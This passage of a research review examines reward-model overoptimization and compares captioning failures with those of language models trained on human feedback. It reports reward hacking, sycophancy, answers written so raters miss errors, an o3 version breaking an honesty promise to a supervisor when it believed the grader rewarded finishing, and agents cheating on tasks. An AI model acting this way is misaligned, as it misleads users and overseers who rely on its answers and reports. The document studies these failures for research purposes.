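The starting policy's average score is set to 0, and one unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance between two policies, so Gao and colleagues took its square root, $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, as their measure of how far a policy had moved. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows directly from n:

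$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the curves well, each with its own constants α and β:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both formulas, α controls the early gains and β controls how soon they turn into losses. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at the start.

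The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10).

### Where true reward peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

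For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*.$$

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values. Best-of-n sampling then peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^2\approx7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55.

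| KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3.6 | 100 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | – | – | **1.48** |
| 250 | – | – | 0.76 |
| 403 | – | – | 0 |

The top of the curve is broad. In this example, reinforcement learning reaches 94% of its maximum gain at a KL divergence of 25, less than halfway to the peak. Stopping somewhat early therefore gives up little of the gain, but training far past the peak eventually erases all of it.

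As in the example, reinforcement learning in practice uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same gain, because best-of-n only selects among answers the starting model already writes. KL divergence can also rise a lot without affecting quality, as it would if a captioning model switched from "couch" to "sofa" everywhere. It is therefore a poor measure for comparing methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

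### Why the curve turns down

Random errors of the most ordinary kind can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the average true reward is then

$$\hat{x}\times\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward}+\text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 have an average true reward of 1, and answers that score 4 have an average of 2. The proxy overestimates the reward, but true reward keeps rising. True reward can fall only if the noise follows a different pattern, such as one with occasional huge errors, or if the proxy is systematically wrong about some outputs. Gao and colleagues expect systematic error to be the main cause and attribute most of β to it. This error grows as optimization produces answers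 less and less like those the proxy was trained on.

Work from late 2026 on how reinforcement learning spreads behaviours helps explain the timing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success. In a small GRPO simulation, a trait that wasn't part of the reward became more common when it correlated positively with reward and rarer when it correlated negatively.

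The same reasoning applies if the trait is quality itself. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output $y$ by $e^{\eta\hat r(y)}$ and rescales, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and η is the strength of optimization. Differentiating the average of any trait $z$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}[z]=\text{Cov}(z,\hat r).$$

True quality therefore rises while it correlates positively with the proxy across the policy's current outputs, and it peaks when that correlation reaches zero.

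A policy might produce three kinds of output: dull, good and exploits. Dull outputs have a true quality and a proxy score of 0, and good outputs have 1 for both. Exploits have a true quality of −1 but a proxy score of 1.5. At the start, only one output in a thousand is an exploit.

| Strength η | Dull | Good | Exploits | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
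| 4 | 2.6% | 95.6% | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.0% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 1.14 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 1.49 | −0.96 |

At first, good outputs mainly replace dull ones, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once the dull outputs are gone, good outputs compete with exploits, which the proxy wrongly ranks higher. The proxy had this flaw from the start, but it hardly mattered while exploits were rare. If the policy never produced an exploit, training would have none to reinforce. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* likewise shows in a simulation that a trait absent from every output can't spread.

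### Better reward models and the KL penalty

True reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 would double the maximum gain and move the peak to a KL divergence of 403, where true reward had dropped back to zero with β at 0.20.

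More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000 of them. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

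KL penalties are common, but adding one affected the gold score much as stopping training early would. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. With the penalty, the policy could reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

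All these results treat the gold model's score as the true reward, and one of the printed examples shows the problem with that. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was a tornado, which is ordinary overoptimization, since its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's but its gold score was −0.34. But the top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole that lets water into its cavity and damages vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge. A person who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge. The gold and proxy models also have the same design and may share mistakes, in which case the experiment would miss some of the overoptimization that people would notice.

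### What later work confirmed and added

Some newer methods adjust the policy directly on pairs of answers, making the answer people preferred more probable relative to the other. These methods still overoptimize, even though they train no separate reward model whose score the policy could exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

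But a quadratic in $d$, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall seem more general than either equation. The choice of formula matters for predictions far beyond the data, because the quadratic falls much faster after its peak.

Aouad and colleagues found the rule for data that the earlier work had lacked. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt, and the policy may move by at most $K$ nats, they prove that

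$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits can be understood with simple arguments. Picking the best of $n$ normal draws gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ and moves the policy roughly $\log n$ nats in KL divergence, so a policy limited to $K$ nats can't gain much more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable answer among those $2M$.

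More data therefore helps very slowly. Even if every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that a policy exceeding this budget moves further than its data can guide it.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data $M$, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Slow, logarithmic growth is therefore well supported, but the smallest proxy gives little evidence for the square root over plain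 $\log M$. The square root fitted significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

The theory limits the gain but doesn't describe the decline after the peak. The experiments used no human ratings and trained no policies; they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, so a developer can't directly use $\log M$ as the KL limit for a training run.

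### A rising score and darker pictures

Developers often see only the proxy score while a model trains, and that score can be misleading. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, a model that generates pictures from text. One reward was UnifiedReward, the same reward model that had led a captioning model to write only ":description". The UnifiedReward score rose throughout training, while the pictures became unnaturally dark. Training with another reward model, HPSv2, led to oversaturated colours.

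Other automatic scores didn't reveal the damage. The first column of the table comes from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether pictures match their descriptions. The other three columns are quality scores that none of the runs used as a reward.

| Reward | Matches description | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
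| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rate in pairs | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

All three quality scores improved with both flawed rewards. The scores may reflect real improvements alongside the colour problems, or they may be biased toward the same features as the reward models. Only human ratings collected during training could show how much the pictures had deteriorated, and when.

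Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four pictures score 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4. Differences too small to be meaningful can therefore affect training as much as large ones.

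Their alternative, in the last row, has a model compare the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. They report that this avoided the dark and oversaturated styles. The scaling problem can't fully explain the difference, because their method also divides win rates by the standard deviation. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which give the same four advantages as before. The two runs also used different judges, and the one that compared pairs may have been harder to exploit.

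### Does captioning show the same curve?

Stiennon and colleagues collected human ratings of summaries at several strengths of optimization. None of the captioning experiments described so far did this for captions, but work in captioning and related fields provides parts of the curve relating human ratings to optimization strength.

| Experiment | Measure of quality | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, captions trained on SPIDEr | Human ratings | Before and after |
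| Google, translations trained on a form of BLEU | Human ratings | Before and after |
| Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, captions trained on CIDEr-D | Share of bad endings | During training |
| Tang and colleagues, captions graded by language models | Correctness, checked by a model | During training |

The first result is consistent with the rising part of the curve and the second with its flat top, but two results aren't enough to establish the curve's shape. Tang and colleagues' run comes closest to showing the whole curve, because correctness eventually fell while the reward kept rising, though correctness is only one part of quality.

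The ROUGE experiment is the best evidence that a word-matching formula can produce the whole curve. But the experiment only involved selecting among finished summaries, not training a model, so it gives little idea of how long SCST can run before captions get worse.

The horizontal axis is also missing, because captioning papers seldom report KL divergence. A rough figure is possible for one picture, the boat beside a building. Both ensembles' top captions for it have 11 words. The typical probability of each word is 0.29 in the supervised ensemble's caption and 0.82 in the caption from the ensemble trained with reinforcement learning, a difference of 1.04 nats per word. If the supervised ensemble's caption really was its most probable one, that ensemble gave the other caption an even lower probability, so reinforcement learning raised the other caption's log-probability by at least 11 nats.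 This figure can't be placed on the curves for language models, because it comes from one caption for an unusual picture, while KL divergence is an average over everything a model writes.

Captioning and RLHF can be compared by proxy score, which captioning papers always report. On that basis, the outcome depends heavily on the reward. Training on CLIPScore or METEOR raised the score but ruined the text. Training on CIDEr-D without the end-of-sequence marker did limited damage, and the share of broken captions levelled off near 50%. A caption can end only once, and CIDEr-D's length penalty and clipping limit the reward for further padding. In the fitted formulas for reward models, by contrast, true reward falls without limit as the policy moves further from its starting point.

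Measuring the full curve for captions would not be hard. Researchers could save the model at several points in an SCST run, compute each version's KL divergence from the supervised model, and have people compare the captions. Guo and colleagues collected 1,000 judgments on 200 pictures to compare two models. At that rate, evaluating five saved models would take about 5,000 judgments.

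## Which captioning failures came back in models trained on human feedback?

A developer who knows that quality will rise and then fall still doesn't know which faults to expect as it falls. Captioning models trained by reinforcement learning padded their sentences, repeated phrases, gave many pictures the same caption and named objects that were not there. Language models trained on human feedback have faults that sound similar, but that similarity alone doesn't show that captioning predicted them.

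Saying that captioning results "predicted" a failure in language models can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the same symptom had already appeared in captions. A stronger claim is that the same mechanism caused both failures, in which case a change to the reward that fixed the captions might also fix the language model. The strongest is that someone used the captioning results to forecast the failure before it appeared in language models.

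### Padding and length

Language models usually write longer answers after training on human feedback. To find out how much of the rise in reward comes from length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO in three settings in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). WebGPT has general questions with answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' votes decide which answer counts as better. RLCD has conversations in which a program generated both the better and worse replies.

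The researchers sorted the answers into bins by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. Suppose short answers earn 0 and long ones earn 1, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but the gain within each bin is zero.

| Setting | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
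|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates show how often language models standing in for human raters preferred the trained model's answer to the supervised model's. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues threw away the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length $L$:

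$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|.$$

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 regardless of its content. This length-based reward did about as well as the learned reward in all three settings.

The simulated raters may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave a higher average of 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty explains the difference. The starting model would have assigned repetitive filler a low probability, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, the length-only model's win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53%.

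Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the reward models, whose scores correlated with answer length at 0.55 to 0.72. Several changes to PPO shortened the answers, but they were always longer than the supervised model's. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently, much of what it had learned from those comparisons was to give longer answers higher scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found the same strong correlation between length and score in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on a different dataset.

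A slight tendency in the comparisons is enough to cause this. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and length is all that the reward model has picked up. Its scores predict choices through their difference, so it will score the longer answer higher by

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.41.$$

The policy can then gain 0.41 in reward by lengthening any answer, so it learns to write longer answers every time, even in the 40% of cases in which people would have chosen the shorter one.

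CIDEr-D also rewarded padding, but only until a caption approached the length of the references, so captioning models added just two or three words. SPICE is the closer precedent for padding in models trained on human feedback. It had no length penalty, and models trained on it wrote captions that ran on until the program cut them off.

Some of the added length in language models may be an improvement, unlike the "with a" added to captions. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough answers above brief, vague ones, and sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. A reward model that ignored length could therefore fail to match people's preferences.

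Nobody seems to have predicted from captioning that RLHF would make outputs longer. Singhal and colleagues trace the observation to earlier RLHF research, starting with Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, and report that those researchers largely dismissed the extra length as an artifact of PPO.

### Repetition

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write short fiction and measured repetition in its stories. In the standard method, a judge gives each story a single score based on a fixed list of criteria (a rubric). Their method has a frozen copy of the starting model compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and adds a new criterion every 100 training steps.

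| Model | Repetition of n-grams | Output entropy, end of training relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise comparisons with changing criteria | 7.52 | 0.93 |

In the model trained under the fixed rubric, repetition rose by 18% and entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, fell by about a quarter. One of the model's stories has a string of stray symbols in the middle of an otherwise normal sentence, much like the odd words in captions from models trained on CLIPScore.

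Motwani and colleagues attribute the repetition to judges that barely penalize a story for reusing its wording. SPICE had the same weakness, so the mechanism seems to be shared, at least in part. But the repetition was much worse in captioning. Captioning models wrote the same word 11 times in a row, while GPT-5.2 still preferred the fixed-rubric model's stories to the starting model's in 57.5% of comparisons.

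The third row of the table shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase repetition. Professional annotators also preferred the stories from the model in that row to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. A language model supplied the rewards, so these results are evidence about learned judges in general more than about human feedback.

The same experiments showed the usual overoptimization curve on a small scale. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

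### Generic output

After SCST, captioning models lacked variety in two ways. They gave nearly the same caption each time they received the same image, and they gave similar captions for different images. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found both problems in language models. RLHF reduced variety compared with supervised training, although it also helped the models cope with unfamiliar inputs. Comparing RLHF with supervised training is the nearest equivalent to comparing a captioning model before and after SCST.

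Later work measured variety after every stage of training and found a more complicated pattern. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions and training data. Two versions went through supervised training, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Think version learned from long worked solutions by two other models, and the Instruct version from a broader mix of sources. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages.

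Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows changes in this variety as a percentage of the original model's.

| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

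On average, most of the loss of variety came before any reinforcement learning. There were exceptions, such as a set of school mathematics problems on which reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety from the Instruct version. Still, someone who compared only the original and final models might have blamed the last stage for a loss that supervised training had caused.

SCST shrank the vocabulary of captions by up to a third, whereas Olmo's variety of meaning fell while its variety of wording stayed about the same or rose. On creative writing prompts, the Think version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it wrote much the same story in different words.

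A model's answers also become more alike when it stops making mistakes, so less variety isn't always a fault. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, only 38% of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, which shows that the model had narrowed its range of good answers on that test.

### Do peaky distributions explain the loss?

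*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during RLHF. One possible cause is Choshen and colleagues' peakiness effect, which can concentrate a model's output distribution even when the reward carries no information.

But an informative reward sharpens the distribution too, even with perfect sampling. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy assigns two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt probabilities in the ratio

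$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

With a penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.3 makes one of two initially equally likely answers about 20 times as probable as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio doesn't change. So the penalty does not by itself preserve variety among answers whose rewards differ slightly, and Karouzos and colleagues count this among the known causes of collapse. The peakiness effect also lowers entropy, so a fall in entropy doesn't show which of the two is responsible. A training run with an uninformative reward, like the one Choshen and colleagues did, would help to separate them.

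Neither explanation accounts for Olmo's largest losses of diversity, because they came from supervised training, which uses no reward and doesn't learn from the model's own samples. Karouzos and colleagues blame the data, since answers from only two teacher models resemble each other. Supervised training can also make a model's outputs less varied if it goes on too long. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a model trained until its loss was almost zero had an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for a moderately trained one. The longer training barely improved its accuracy, as it solved 15.8% of mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 15.2% for the moderately trained model.

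RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence against strong sharpening by reinforcement learning, because that training changed the model much less, and a model that hardly changes also keeps its variety. The RL-Zero versions answered 49% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly on the first try, about the same as the original model's 56%, while the Think version reached 93%. The RL-Zero versions' stories were also no better than the original model's.

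Researchers still disagree about how much of the loss of variety reinforcement learning causes. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) concludes in its literature summary that reinforcement learning on preferences consistently reduces variety compared with supervised training. A LessWrong post disagrees in its title, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*. Both could be right about different models, since the outcome depends on how varied a model's outputs were when reinforcement learning began. Supervised models trained on COCO had learned from captions by many different people, so SCST had more variety to remove.

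Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty, which shows that they expected some collapse, but this worry was common throughout reinforcement learning and need not have come from captioning. Choshen and colleagues' paper did reach people working on RLHF. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites it, though for the point that training is unstable.

### Fluent falsehood

Language models state falsehoods even before they are trained on human feedback, just as captioning models named absent objects before SCST. The question is whether training on preferences makes the falsehoods worse.

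Training on human feedback can affect a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, language models are often well calibrated before human feedback and may become less so afterwards, because training skews the distribution toward answers that were already likely. SCST had likewise made captioning models more confident in their words, whether right or wrong. Poor calibration makes false statements harder to catch, because a guess looks as confident as a reliable answer, but it doesn't by itself add false statements.

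Preference training can also reward guessing, depending on how well raters check. Suppose an evasive answer earns 0, an answer that raters believe earns 1, and an answer that they recognise as wrong earns −1. If the model's guess is right with probability $p$, and raters spot a wrong answer with probability $d$, guessing earns on average

$$p+(1-p)(1-2d).$$

If raters catch every error, guessing raises the expected reward only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. If they catch 80% of errors, guessing raises it whenever the guess has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If they catch half or fewer, guessing always raises it. CIDEr-D created a similar incentive, since a wrong noun lowered a caption's score only a little more than a right one raised it. That threshold came from the arithmetic of n-grams, whereas the threshold in RLHF depends on the raters' knowledge and patience.

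It is less clear how much this incentive raises the rate of falsehoods in practice. Even in captioning, SCST did not always increase hallucination, and Lu and colleagues' model stayed about as factual when its reward left out correctness. Human feedback can also reduce falsehoods if raters check facts carefully and mark errors down. The similarity to captioning is therefore clearer in the incentive than in the measured effect of reinforcement learning.

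### Agreeing with the user

Some failures of language models have no counterpart in the older captioning work. The best known is sycophancy, which *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg et al., 2025) describes as sacrificing truthfulness for the user's agreement. For example, a model might accept that Nice is the capital of France because the user said so.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues extended the idea to social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image, for example by approving of something the user did. They found high rates of it in the 11 models they tested. Cheng (2025) explains that neither users nor developers can easily tell whether a particular reply is sycophantic, because personal questions often have no agreed right answer. Studies use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours, so rates from different tests are not comparable.

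Human feedback could amplify sycophancy the same way it amplifies length. If raters choose the agreeable answer slightly more often, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the policy earns more reward by agreeing every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026), cited in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), is a paper on this topic.

Captioning models trained on CIDEr could not have learned to agree with a user's opinion, because they received only a picture. A kind of flattery did appear when language models began to grade captions, as some captions included claims that they were complete and correct. The task had not changed, so this new failure must have come from the new kind of grader.

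### Misleading the people who grade

A captioning metric can misjudge a caption, but it applies the same formula to every caption. With human raters, the way an answer is written can change which errors they notice. In the example above, if a guess has a 30% chance of being right and raters catch 80% of errors, the average reward for guessing is −0.12, so training discourages it. If the answer is written so that raters catch only half of its errors, the average reward rises to 0.30. A higher reward can therefore come from making fewer errors or from making them harder to notice.

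Dewey Labs' *why does ai always agree with you* describes a Princeton University experiment in which Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths gave 557 people a reasoning task with different AI assistants. With an unbiased assistant, 29.5% found the correct answer, compared with 5.9% in the comparison group. About as many people failed with ordinary ChatGPT as with an assistant instructed to be sycophantic. The experiment shows that agreeable assistants can mislead people, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to exploit this vulnerability, because it didn't compare one model before and after human feedback.

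### Modelling the grader

Captioning models found high-scoring phrases by trial and error, with no information about CIDEr and no way to represent it. A large language model is trained on text about graders, tests and reinforcement learning, so it can form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition excludes models that earn high scores without representing their grader, as the captioning models did.

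Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like a well-behaved one as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards one behaviour while the developer (or user) prefers another. The other copy's documents stated the reverse.
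3. They gave both copies the same task, without mentioning these preferences, and measured how differently they behaved.

They did not simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or realise it was being tested. The models came from different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor and could finish its work only by breaking that promise.

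| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as the type of quotation marks, although the strength of the trend varied. Sensitivity to other parties' preferences changed little.

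The late version of o3 changed its behaviour because its beliefs about the reward had changed, even though it received no new rewards. No such experiment would work on a captioning model. If a model had learned to write "with a" and someone changed the reward after training, it would keep writing the phrase until further training removed the habit.

Much of the reward in such runs comes from automatic checks, so this was not RLHF in the strict sense. That makes it closer to captioning, yet it produced a failure that captioning never showed. The size and knowledge of the policy evidently matter as well as the source of the reward. Højmark and colleagues don't mention captions. Their earlier examples of models that do the right thing for the wrong reason are a game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a pneumonia-diagnosis system that had learned to recognise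 hospitals.

Models released in late 2026 differ widely in how often they cheat. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, runs agents through 25 ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated. The figure is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

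Some models cheat rarely, so training at this scale does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. But the test doesn't show why a model scores well. The model could be trying to do the task as intended, or it could suspect that someone is checking. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish these explanations, but it requires retraining the model, which outsiders often can't do.

### How much of the likeness is hindsight?

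A sceptic could object that these comparisons start from the known faults of language models and then search the captioning literature for something similar. That literature is large and varied enough to contain a match for almost any fault. Training on SPICE made captions run on to the length limit, while training on UnifiedReward shrank them to a single word, so someone could have found a precedent whether RLHF had made answers longer or shorter.

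In 2019, a careful reader of the captioning papers might have predicted from SCST on CIDEr that language models would produce unfinished sentences, a smaller vocabulary and sharper probabilities. Only the sharper probabilities clearly came true. These studies of language models don't describe unfinished sentences as a fault, and Olmo's wording stayed varied.

Part of the explanation is that captioning models were small and wrote poorly even before SCST. They had learned little grammar, and SCST had no KL penalty to preserve it. The fragments also depended on a quirk in one metric's formula. People notice an unfinished sentence at once, so a reward model trained on their choices is unlikely to favour one.

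Small models and crude formulas don't fully explain these failures. Stiennon and colleagues' policy could write good summaries before it learned to end them with "pls", and Qwen3-4B could write stories without stray symbols. Starting with a fluent model makes degenerate text less likely, but enough training can still produce it. A grader can also cause repetition and padding without relying on n-grams, if it gives credit for added text and takes little or nothing away when that text is worthless.

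The table applies the three senses of prediction to each failure. "None known" in the last column means that there is no known documented forecast that drew on captioning, though an obscure one may exist.

| Failure in language models | Same symptom in captions trained on formulas or CLIPScore? | Same mechanism? | Forecast from captioning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Yes | Partly. Both rewards favour added words, but CIDEr-D stops doing so near the references' length | None known |
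| Repetition | Yes, and far worse | Probably. The grader barely penalises it | None known |
| Generic output | Partly. Meanings narrow, but vocabulary need not | Partly. Reinforcement learning sharpens the distribution, but narrow supervised data can matter more | Researchers expected collapse, but not clearly because of captions |
| Fluent falsehood | Yes | Similar incentive to guess, but the effect of preference training is uncertain | None known |
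| Sycophancy | No | No. It needs a user with views to affirm | None known |
| Misleading human raters | No | No. A caption can't change how a formula works | None known |
| Modelling the grader | No | No. It needs a model with beliefs about its reward | None known |

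## Which remedies carried over, and did they work?

Some failures in captioning models and language models have the same cause, such as a grader that rewards extra words, so a remedy for one might also work for the other. Researchers in both fields have tried to keep models close to human text, make training updates less noisy, combine several rewards and repair flawed ones. But researchers can arrive at the same formula independently, so the best evidence that a remedy carried over is a later paper that cites the earlier one as its source.

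### Adding a supervised loss

SCST's objective contained only the score, so nothing in it directly favoured natural wording. One remedy is to keep some cross-entropy training alongside the reward, as Google did for translation in 2016. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, cite Google's version and combine the same idea with SCST. Their model summarised news articles, and the reward was ROUGE-L. They expected the model to game ROUGE, so they also trained it on

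$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma\,L_{\text{SCST}}+(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984.$$

Five Mechanical Turk workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| SCST | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

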